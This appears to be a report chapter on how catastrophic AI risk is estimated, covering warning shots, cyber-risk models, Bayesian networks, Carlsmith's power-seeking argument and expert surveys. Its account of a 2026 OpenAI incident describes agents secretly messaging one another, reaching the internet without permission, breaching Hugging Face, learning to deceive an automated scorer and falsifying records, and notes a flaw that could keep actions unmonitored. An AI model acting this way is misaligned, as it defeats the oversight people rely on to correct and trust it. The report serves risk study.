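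People who expect a sharp acceleration usually estimate a higher risk, because safeguards, laws and habits would have less time to adapt. Sceptics point to bottlenecks that more AI researchers would not remove, such as shortages of chips, electricity and data. The Office uses such limits to explain the slowdown in its first two scenarios. It also warns against reading too much into tests of software engineering, where progress is easiest to measure.

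### Warnings, and whether anyone acts on them

Assessors often expect AI to cause small problems before large ones, and they assume that people will respond. In Augmented Growth, for example, developers improve their safeguards and allied governments agree on standards in response to dangerous incidents. There is a precedent in air travel, which became much safer partly because investigators studied crashes and regulators acted on their findings.

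Assuming that a clear warning would always prevent a catastrophe can greatly reduce the estimated risk. Suppose the risk would be 5% if nobody responded to earlier incidents, and there is an 80% chance that a clear warning comes first. Under this assumption, the risk is 1%. But people also have to recognise the warning and act in time. If there is a 60% chance that they recognise it and then a 50% chance that they act in time, the warning prevents the catastrophe in only 24% of cases (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5), and the risk is 3.8%.

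Events at OpenAI in 2026 provide some evidence on each of these steps. The company was testing how well its models could attack software. To measure the models' full ability, it had left off many of the safeguards used in its public products. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in May. By late May, a team at the company had noticed this and seen an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, monitoring software raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

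On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to communicate. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, after another alert, that its own agents were probably responsible. It then stopped the tests and, over the following days, shut down the family of research models involved.

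People who saw warning signs before the Hugging Face breach did not grasp their importance or did not tell those who could have acted. This is the main criticism in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, and calls the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

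Three outside researchers also examined the breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They did not check the company's own account.

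Early explanations of the agents' behaviour were incomplete. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents spent most of their effort learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. Some also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

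A sceptic can fairly say that the breach was far from a catastrophe. The agents had a narrow aim, the known damage was limited, and some agents refused to join in. OpenAI also found that its usual product settings could make such behaviour more than 100 times less likely. The reports contain no evidence of harm near California's threshold for a catastrophe, or of a path from stolen computer credentials to mass deaths.

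Nobody told the agents to attack, so a fault tree that began with "a capable group decides to attack" would have missed the scenario. OpenAI now advises organisations not to assume that a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous human direction or proceeds linearly. In the cases the investigators saw, agents falsified records to fool a scoring program. If later systems used similar methods against human investigators, the next warning could be much harder to see.

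The breach was not an isolated case. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The rate of such incidents cannot be calculated because nobody has published how many comparable tasks agents completed without incident. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

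OpenAI responded much more strongly after July than before. It paused a type of training for the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold, and gave staff clearer rules for stopping dangerous activity. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that training restarted on 1 October. The pauses show that a leading developer will accept some delay after a serious incident, but not that it would stop for a year or that its competitors would wait.

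Public institutions moved more slowly. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing on 30 September at which the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause, and senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. That month, the heads of several AI companies also signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described Congress as still trying to catch up with the technology. If progress accelerates as in Take-Off, legislators would need to move much faster for a warning to be useful.

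### Whether safeguards and defenders keep pace

Even if people respond, attackers' abilities may grow faster than defences. In Slow Burn, defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit most of them. In Open Frontier, attackers have the advantage. Both outcomes are plausible because the same model can help either side, and a small difference in how much each side benefits can have a large effect.

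An assessor who keeps the barriers in the outage tree at their present strength is assuming that attackers and defenders improve equally fast. In that tree, the annual chance of an intrusion was 0.28%. If better AI made each of the operator's two barriers twice as likely to fail, the chance would rise to 1.12%. If the operator used the same AI to halve both failure rates, it would fall to 0.07%, so the two results differ by a factor of sixteen.

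The events at OpenAI support both views. The company repaired one weakness in early July, and within days the agents found others that nobody had known about. The software that monitors models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had by then used what it knew about the agents' actions to refine its monitoring, so the result may not apply to a different kind of misbehaviour.

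OpenAI later used teams of agents to attack its own defences and fixed the flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times, developers had corrected the fault in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. AI can find flaws quickly, but people still have to publish and install the fixes. Many smaller organisations are likely to be slower at this than a large AI company, and OpenAI expects other developers' models to gain comparable abilities soon.

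Outside checks also lag behind developers' fixes. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research described several more weaknesses they had found at OpenAI in a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws that affected safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this. An assessor who accepts a developer's account of its safeguards may therefore be relying on claims that nobody independent has checked.

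The table shows the scenarios that an assessor can overlook by making each assumption, and by making the opposite one.

| Assumption | Scenario it leaves out | Scenario the opposite assumption leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI only worsens known dangers | Agents attack a company although no person wanted them to | Criminals use an obedient model to spread a virus |
| Harm comes in one decisive event | Years of disruption leave a country unable to survive an ordinary shock | A single AI-assisted attack causes disaster in a stable society |
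| Capabilities rise steadily | AI speeds up its own development and leaves safeguards behind | Cheap, widely available models cause serious harm after progress slows |
| Warnings come and people respond in time | Staff see an early sign, misjudge it and continue | An incident prompts governments to agree on effective standards |
| Safeguards and defenders keep pace | Attackers exploit a flaw for which a repair exists but few have installed it | Defenders use the same AI to find and fix most flaws first |

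## How is a probability calculated from a scenario?

Analysts turn a scenario into a probability by estimating each step and combining the estimates. The outage tree used invented figures, but two published calculations use real judgements. One estimates how much damage criminals and states could do with AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the other estimates the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The cyber analysts could start from records because criminals attack companies every day. Nobody has seen an AI take power from humanity, so the second calculation depends almost entirely on one philosopher's judgement.

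### Ransomware without AI

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method. Analysts choose a scenario, break it into factors that can be estimated, and estimate the risk without AI. They then select tests that indicate what an AI model can do, ask experts how each level of ability would change the factors, and combine the answers into a range for the total risk.

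Most of the same researchers, who work mainly at the organisation SaferAI, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The attackers range from hobbyists who send phishing emails to states that spy on defence companies. The researchers studied one scenario more closely than the rest, in which moderately capable criminals exploit a flaw in a small company's internet-facing software, copy its data and encrypt the originals. The criminals then demand money both to unlock the data and to keep the copies secret.

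The yearly damage from such attacks is the number of criminal groups multiplied by the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each of several stages. This table shows the calculation with illustrative figures.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
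| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Chance of running malicious software there | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance of spreading to the important computers | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance of copying and encrypting the data | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Damage per successful attack | $400,000 | $480,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $90 million | $269 million |

Without AI, the groups make 100 × 50 = 5,000 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 4.5% chance of success, so about 225 succeed, and at $400,000 each they cost $90 million. With AI, six of the seven factors each rise by a fifth, which almost triples the loss because 1.2⁶ is about 2.99.

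The left-hand column is the baseline, which Murray and colleagues define as a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest test task the analysts use. They filled in their baselines from police and government reports, security companies' data and case studies, mostly from the previous two or three years, when few attackers relied on AI. An expert then reviewed each model. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues sent one of them twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified, and he objected to all three. This shows that one expert could spot a wrong figure, but he could still have shared any mistakes the researchers made in the other nine.

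Records of cyberattacks have large gaps. Attackers publicise their successes and keep quiet about their failures, while companies often hide attacks and may never notice some of them. Calculating a success rate requires counts of both successes and attempts, but analysts have only a rough count of successes. In early 2025, for example, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month. The case shows what one person could do with AI, but little about how many others tried and failed.

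Incident databases also seldom record whether attackers used AI. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop expected the baseline to become harder to estimate as AI becomes part of ordinary work and fewer attacks happen without it.

### How a test score becomes uplift

To fill in the right-hand column, the analysts need to know how much a given AI model would help. They start with its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark.

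The analysts then asked experts to imagine a model for which a particular task was the hardest it could reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The experts estimated how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete a given stage of the attack. Their answers for five tasks of increasing difficulty give five points on a curve, which the analysts can use to estimate this probability for any model with a known score. They can also estimate the risk from models that do not exist yet.

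Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The small-company ransomware scenario alone required each expert to make 50 judgements, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. They went through these twice, with a group discussion in between. To save time, the researchers assumed no uplift for stages that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time, so one row of the table does not change. Some answers still looked careless. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five levels.

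The process takes weeks or months, so the researchers also simulated experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it five invented profiles, such as a specialist who breaks into companies' networks to test their defences. For the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. Because these factors are multiplied together, two that are each 70% too low make the total about eleven times too low. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

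Human experts estimated uplift for only one scenario, so the results for the other eight come from simulated experts. One human specialist checked these results for implausible values. Jackson and colleagues point out that using language models to judge how dangerous language models are is circular. A systematic bias in the models could affect both the simulated experts and the models they assess.

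### From best guesses to a range

Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. The analysts fit a curve to these answers. For a probability, they use a Beta distribution, which lies entirely between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as damage, they use a PERT distribution, a version of the Beta distribution with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its average is:

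(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the most likely damage per attack with AI is $480,000, as in the table, and the fitted curve runs from $200,000 to $2 million. The average is then about $687,000. Using this average instead of the most likely value raises the expected loss from $269 million to $384 million a year. Two analysts with the same best guesses can therefore get different totals if one thinks the worst cases could be much worse.

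A Monte Carlo simulation combines the curves by drawing from them at random. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws one value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. The spread of results over thousands of runs shows how uncertain the expected annual loss is. If 5% of the runs exceed $1 billion, for example, the analysts can report a 5% chance that the expected loss is above $1 billion a year.

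Taking all the values in a run from the same expert preserves the connections between that expert's answers. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles both the number of attacks and their chance of success, and another thinks it changes neither. If each run uses only one expert's answers, AI multiplies the risk by 4 in half of the runs and leaves it unchanged in the rest. If the computer instead chose an expert separately for each value, AI would double the risk in half of the runs, which neither expert believes.

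The range describes only uncertainty about the average loss. If all the experts were certain that the average was $269 million, the simulation would show no spread, even though actual losses would still vary from year to year. A few extreme attacks may also account for much of the damage. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the risk in such cases and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

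### What the nine cyber models show

The cyber study compares the baseline with two levels of AI. One represents the best models of October 2025, which could complete 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The other is a model that can solve all the tasks. With the October 2025 models, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by low-skilled attackers. The estimated risk rose further with the stronger model.

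The estimated risk fell for espionage by states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often replaced the baseline curves, which had long upper tails, with narrower, more symmetrical ones. This lowered the average even where the best guess barely changed, so the fall is weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

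The researchers compare the logarithm of each factor's rise to see which factors contribute most to the overall increase, since the logarithms of multiplied factors add up. In the illustrative table, the increase is made up of six equal rises. Three are in the chance of success, which therefore accounts for half of the increase, while more groups, more attempts and greater damage account for a sixth each. In the actual models, no factor dominated across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The researchers also found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped beginners or experts more.

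Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the phishing result shows one reason. Phishing is the scenario with the largest increase, but it is also one of those to which the benchmarks are least relevant. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI can deceive people, so the experts had to infer this ability from the AI's skill at finding software flaws.

The study also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders do not improve, both of which make the risk look larger. In the table, if attackers had only a 30% chance of getting round the safeguards, the expected loss would be $144 million instead of $269 million. But the models include only the routes to success that the analysts drew, which makes the risk look smaller, and nobody knows which errors are larger.

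The choice of scenarios also favours familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that an AI agent might itself become an attacker, but thought such cases would make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. All nine scenarios begin with a human attacker, so none of them covers the Hugging Face breach that happened seven months later. The breach did limited damage, so the researchers may still have been right about the size of the risk.

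The method makes predictions that others can check. One ransomware model predicts that, once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. If no increase appeared, that would count strongly against the model. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI abilities, defences and criminals' habits all change at once.

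### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

Researchers can measure uplift directly with a randomised trial, in which they give some participants access to AI and compare their performance with that of participants without it. In a trial reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to do biology laboratory work, some with language models and the internet, and the others with the internet only. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five.

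The trial was too small to show that AI gives no help with such work. If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual statistical formula. To have an 80% chance, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group. The low completion rate is reassuring about novices in general, but how much AI helped them remains uncertain.

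An analysis after the trial used more of the data by including performance on each task. AI made participants an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

This uncertainty grows quickly when a plan depends on several tasks. Suppose it required five, each hard enough for the full effect to apply. A ratio of 1.4 per task would make the plan about 5 times as likely to succeed. A ratio of 0.74 would cut its chance of success by almost four-fifths, and a ratio of 2.62 would multiply it by more than 120. A risk analyst who entered only the central figure of 1.4 would hide nearly all of this uncertainty.

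The participants also used models from mid-2025, so the trial gives little information about the uplift from later models. Any such trial has this problem, because developers release new models while researchers recruit people, observe them for weeks and publish the results. Trials are also impossible for some attackers. Murray and colleagues observe that nobody can recruit a state's best hackers and assign half of them to spy without AI. Benchmarks are faster and can extend to future models, but an expert still has to guess what a score means outside the test.

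### Updating the estimate with a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of connected variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of others. Each variable, or node, has a set of possible states, each with a probability, and arrows show which nodes influence which. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to estimate how close an AI model is to an unacceptable level of risk.

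In a small example network for phishing, with illustrative figures, one node is the quality of the messages that an AI model can write, which has a 20% chance of being at expert level. An arrow leads from it to a second node, which is whether a phishing campaign breaks into a company. The chance of a break-in is 30% if the messages are at expert level and 10% if not, so the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 14%.

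Suppose the model then passes a test of its writing. An expert-level model would pass 90% of the time, and a weaker one 20% of the time. Before the test, the chance that the model was expert-level and would pass was 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, and the chance that it was weaker and would pass was 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. Given the pass, the probability that it is expert-level is 18/34, or about 53%. The network uses this probability to recalculate the chance of a break-in, which rises to about 21%, so the analysts do not have to estimate it again.

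A network can also combine experts' opinions with data. An analyst can treat an expert's judgement as a number of observed cases, using more cases for a more confident expert. If an expert's estimate of 20% counts as ten cases, it is treated as two successes in ten attempts. If investigators later observe 12 successes in 30 real attempts, the combined estimate is (2 + 12) / (10 + 30) = 35%. The expert's opinion affects the estimate less as more real attempts are recorded.

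Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but simpler ones. The chance of completing each stage depends on the benchmark score and on success at the previous stage. This is enough to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but the researchers accept that it cannot answer every question about how one stage affects another. They also trace one attack at a time, in considerable detail. Jackson and colleagues want to connect several threats and defences in one network, so that evidence of a better email filter, for example, would lower the estimate just as evidence of a better AI model raises it.

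The extra connections require more probability estimates. A yes-or-no node that depends on ten other yes-or-no nodes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of their values. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions.

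### Six premises for loss of control

The best-known calculation for loss of control appears in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith released in 2021. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave a probability for each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
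|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their own situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
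| This continues until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. With so many premises, modest increases in their probabilities can double the result, such as raising each of the first five by 15%, so that 40% becomes 46% and 80% becomes 92%.

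Other researchers and philosophers reviewed the report, and their overall probabilities for the same argument ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. Fairly ordinary differences of opinion about the premises can produce such a spread. Giving every premise 90% results in an overall probability of 53%, while giving each 50% results in 1.6% and giving each 30% results in 0.07%.

The table helps to show where people disagree. Some people reject Carlsmith's figure because they expect very capable AI much sooner than he did, but treating its arrival as certain would raise the total only from 5.1% to 7.9%. The two premises at 40% could raise the total more, because there is more room to increase them. They concern how hard it is to build AI that does not seek power, and whether people could stop a power-seeking AI once it had begun to do serious damage.

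The same calculation can be used to update the estimate as events unfold. If AI systems that sought power had already caused $1 trillion of damage, the first four premises would be true, and the remaining risk on Carlsmith's figures would be 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%. In practice, people would also have reason to revise those two figures, based on how the damage happened and how governments responded.

Carlsmith's estimate is much harder to check in advance than the cyber study. Analysts can count ransomware attacks each year and compare the numbers with a forecast. They can also watch whether developers build more capable AI systems and whether companies want to use them, but they have no past cases from which to estimate how often an AI's attempt to gain power would permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's figures are best read as one person's opinion, stated precisely enough for others to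 examine line by line.

### When the steps depend on one another

Suppose a company has two safeguards against a dangerous AI agent, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together 1% of the time. But suppose a shared cause, such as a fault in the computer system they both run on, disables both 5% of the time. If each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, it must also fail by itself in about 5.3% of the remaining cases. The chance that both fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053, or about 5.3%, which is more than five times the figure for independent failures.

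Analysts can avoid the error by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, as Carlsmith does and as Murray and colleagues do. Multiplying these conditional probabilities is correct even when the steps are closely connected. However, people find it hard to imagine the earlier steps fully and often give the same figure they would have given without the assumption.

This error can be large. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of three steps towards a catastrophe has a 90% probability if it is hard and 10% if it is easy. Someone who considers the steps separately will put each at 50% and multiply them to get 12.5%. The true probability of catastrophe is half of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 plus half of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is 36.5%. A careful estimator would give 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and 89% for the third, because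 each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control.

The cyber models partly address this problem, because the benchmark score represents some of the ability that different stages of an attack all require. But Murray and colleagues leave out other connections, such as the one between the number of attackers and the chance of success. More criminals would presumably try attacks if they became more likely to succeed. The number of possible links also grows faster than the number of factors. Jackson and colleagues note that five factors have ten pairs, and ten factors have forty-five. They add that most current risk models assume independence, although this is rarely justified.

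Dependence can also reduce the risk. An AI agent's first attack may alert the defenders and make a further attack less likely to succeed. An analyst who ignored this would overestimate the danger.

### Do long chains bias the result?

Some critics argue that dividing a scenario into many steps makes it look too unlikely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so every additional step lowers the overall probability. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%. Few people can reliably tell an 80% chance from a 95% chance for an event they have never seen. People also forget to raise the probabilities of later steps to reflect what they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened.

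Other critics think that a chain of premises makes the conclusion look too likely. Each premise sounds reasonable by itself, and a reader who has no evidence may choose a moderate figure such as 40% out of politeness or caution. Multiplying six moderate figures cannot produce a very small probability. A sceptic who gives every premise the same probability has to choose 32% to reach 1 in 1,000, or 10% to reach 1 in a million. A sceptic can instead give a single premise a probability near zero, but this can feel unreasonable when the person asking has presented all six as open questions. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, has argued that the report gives too little support for the claim that advanced AI would seek power at all. If he is right, 40% is far too high a starting point for that part of the argument.

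Both complaints can be correct about different people. Which one applies also depends on how the argument is divided. Suppose an analyst asks what must go right for humanity to keep control of AI, and lists four conditions: developers find a reliable method of control, every leading company uses it, governments stop those that refuse, and nobody steals an uncontrolled model. If each condition has an 80% chance, the chance of meeting all four is only 41%, which appears to leave a 59% chance of disaster. The same analyst might get 5% from Carlsmith's premises. Such a gap would mean that at least one set of answers was wrong, or that the two lists described different outcomes. For instance, people might regain control after one of the four conditions had failed.

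Defenders of the method reply that a single overall guess is subject to the same biases. Someone who says "5%" without giving reasons may be making several of these errors at once, and nobody else can find them. With a chain, a critic can point to the figure that seems wrong and calculate how much correcting it would change the total. An analyst can also guess the total before filling in the steps, then compare the two results and try to explain the difference.

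Splitting a scenario into more steps does not always improve the estimate. Murray and colleagues break a stage down until an expert can estimate it, but stop if the division would add more error than it removes. For example, an expert may know from experience how often a certain kind of attacker gets into a company's network. If the analyst instead asks about three specific ways in, the expert's answers will leave out any other ways that the overall figure would have included. Different experts may also have different attacks in mind, so their combined figures describe no attack that could actually happen.

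Omitting some routes to catastrophe is a separate problem from bias in the figures. Carlsmith's total covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power, so it excludes a pandemic that terrorists cause with AI's help, or a gradual loss of human influence to AI systems that never disobey anyone. If the omitted routes had a combined probability of 5% and were independent of the route he counts, the total would be about 9.9%.

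Engineers sometimes represent such omissions with a "leak" term, a small probability that the event happens by a route missing from the tree. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledged that they had not found every route. The choice makes little difference when the known risk is high. If the modelled chance is 30% and the leak is 1%, the total is 30.7%. When the known risk is low, the leak can make up most of the total, as the missing maintenance route did in the outage tree. The estimate then depends mostly on a number for which the analyst has no scenario.

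## What do expert surveys and forecasters say, and how far can they be trusted?

Carlsmith's estimate for loss of control was one philosopher's opinion. Surveys and forecasting tournaments gather many opinions, so researchers can see how widely people disagree and test how much the answers depend on the question. The median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in one group of well-informed people and 0.12% in another, even after the two groups had spent weeks discussing the subject with each other.

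### The main estimates

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports on the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 people took part. The 1,321 people who estimated how likely future AI progress was to wipe out humanity, or to disempower it in a similarly severe and lasting way, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Across different versions of this question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022.

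*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, covers the next round, which took place in December 2024. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, gives results from a December 2024 survey that is probably the same one. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%, while a quarter put it at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. The median appears to have doubled since 2023, but the difference might come from the wording, because one of the 2023 questions already had a median of 10%.

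The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and 80 "superforecasters", people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, were unusually accurate. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

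The Forecasting Research Institute then arranged an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes 22 participants in two groups, a concerned group of experts and a sceptical group mainly of superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

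The most recent large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly questions experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the panel answered questions about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute asked separately about slow AI progress to 2030, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

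| Group and date | Event | Median | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | 10% | Middle half of answers from 1% to 25% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 12% for the death of over 10% of humanity |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | About 2% for the death of over 10% of humanity |
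| Concerned group after discussion | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 25% before discussion |
| Sceptical group after discussion | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.1% before discussion |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2050 | 2% | 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid |

The overall LEAP figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also gives 0.3% by 2030. For 2100, the panel's median expert gave 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one. The institute also calculated the share of all catastrophic risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median was about 30% in the slow world and 67% in the rapid one.

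The panel gave much higher probabilities to smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's median was 35%. The causes the forecasters mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters therefore take harm from AI seriously, and they disagree with experts mostly about whether the harm could become large enough to threaten humanity.

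### How structured elicitation works

The simplest way to collect opinions is to send a questionnaire once and report the median, as AI Impacts does. Expert elicitation adds steps meant to reduce known errors in judgement.

In the Delphi method, experts answer alone and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and harder for a senior person to dominate. Saeri and colleagues used three rounds with their 272 experts. The experts judged 18 of the 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added safeguards. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5% when the experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures.

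The Delphi method includes no check that a group's estimates are consistent with one another. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied total is lower, but it cannot be below 21.5%, the highest estimate for a single risk. Asking the experts directly for the chance of any AI catastrophe would have shown whether they accepted such a total.

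The IDEA protocol is named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the question and give private first estimates. They then discuss their differences with a facilitator, mainly to find out whether they interpreted the question differently or know different facts. Finally, they give second private estimates, which the facilitator averages. Each estimate consists of a range, a best guess and a degree of confidence. Experts consider the extremes first, which makes them less likely to settle on one number too early. Murray and colleagues' nine cybersecurity experts followed a similar procedure and gave their answers in the same form.

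Both procedures usually give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they judge their own uncertainty well. The experts answer the questions of interest and also "seed" questions from the same field, to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, they give a median, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

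Out of 20 seed questions, the true answer should therefore fall below the low value about once, between the low value and the median nine times, between the median and the high value nine times, and above the high value once. The analyst compares this pattern with the expert's results. If s is the observed share in each of the four ranges and p is the expected share, the mismatch is:

I = sum of s × ln(s / p)

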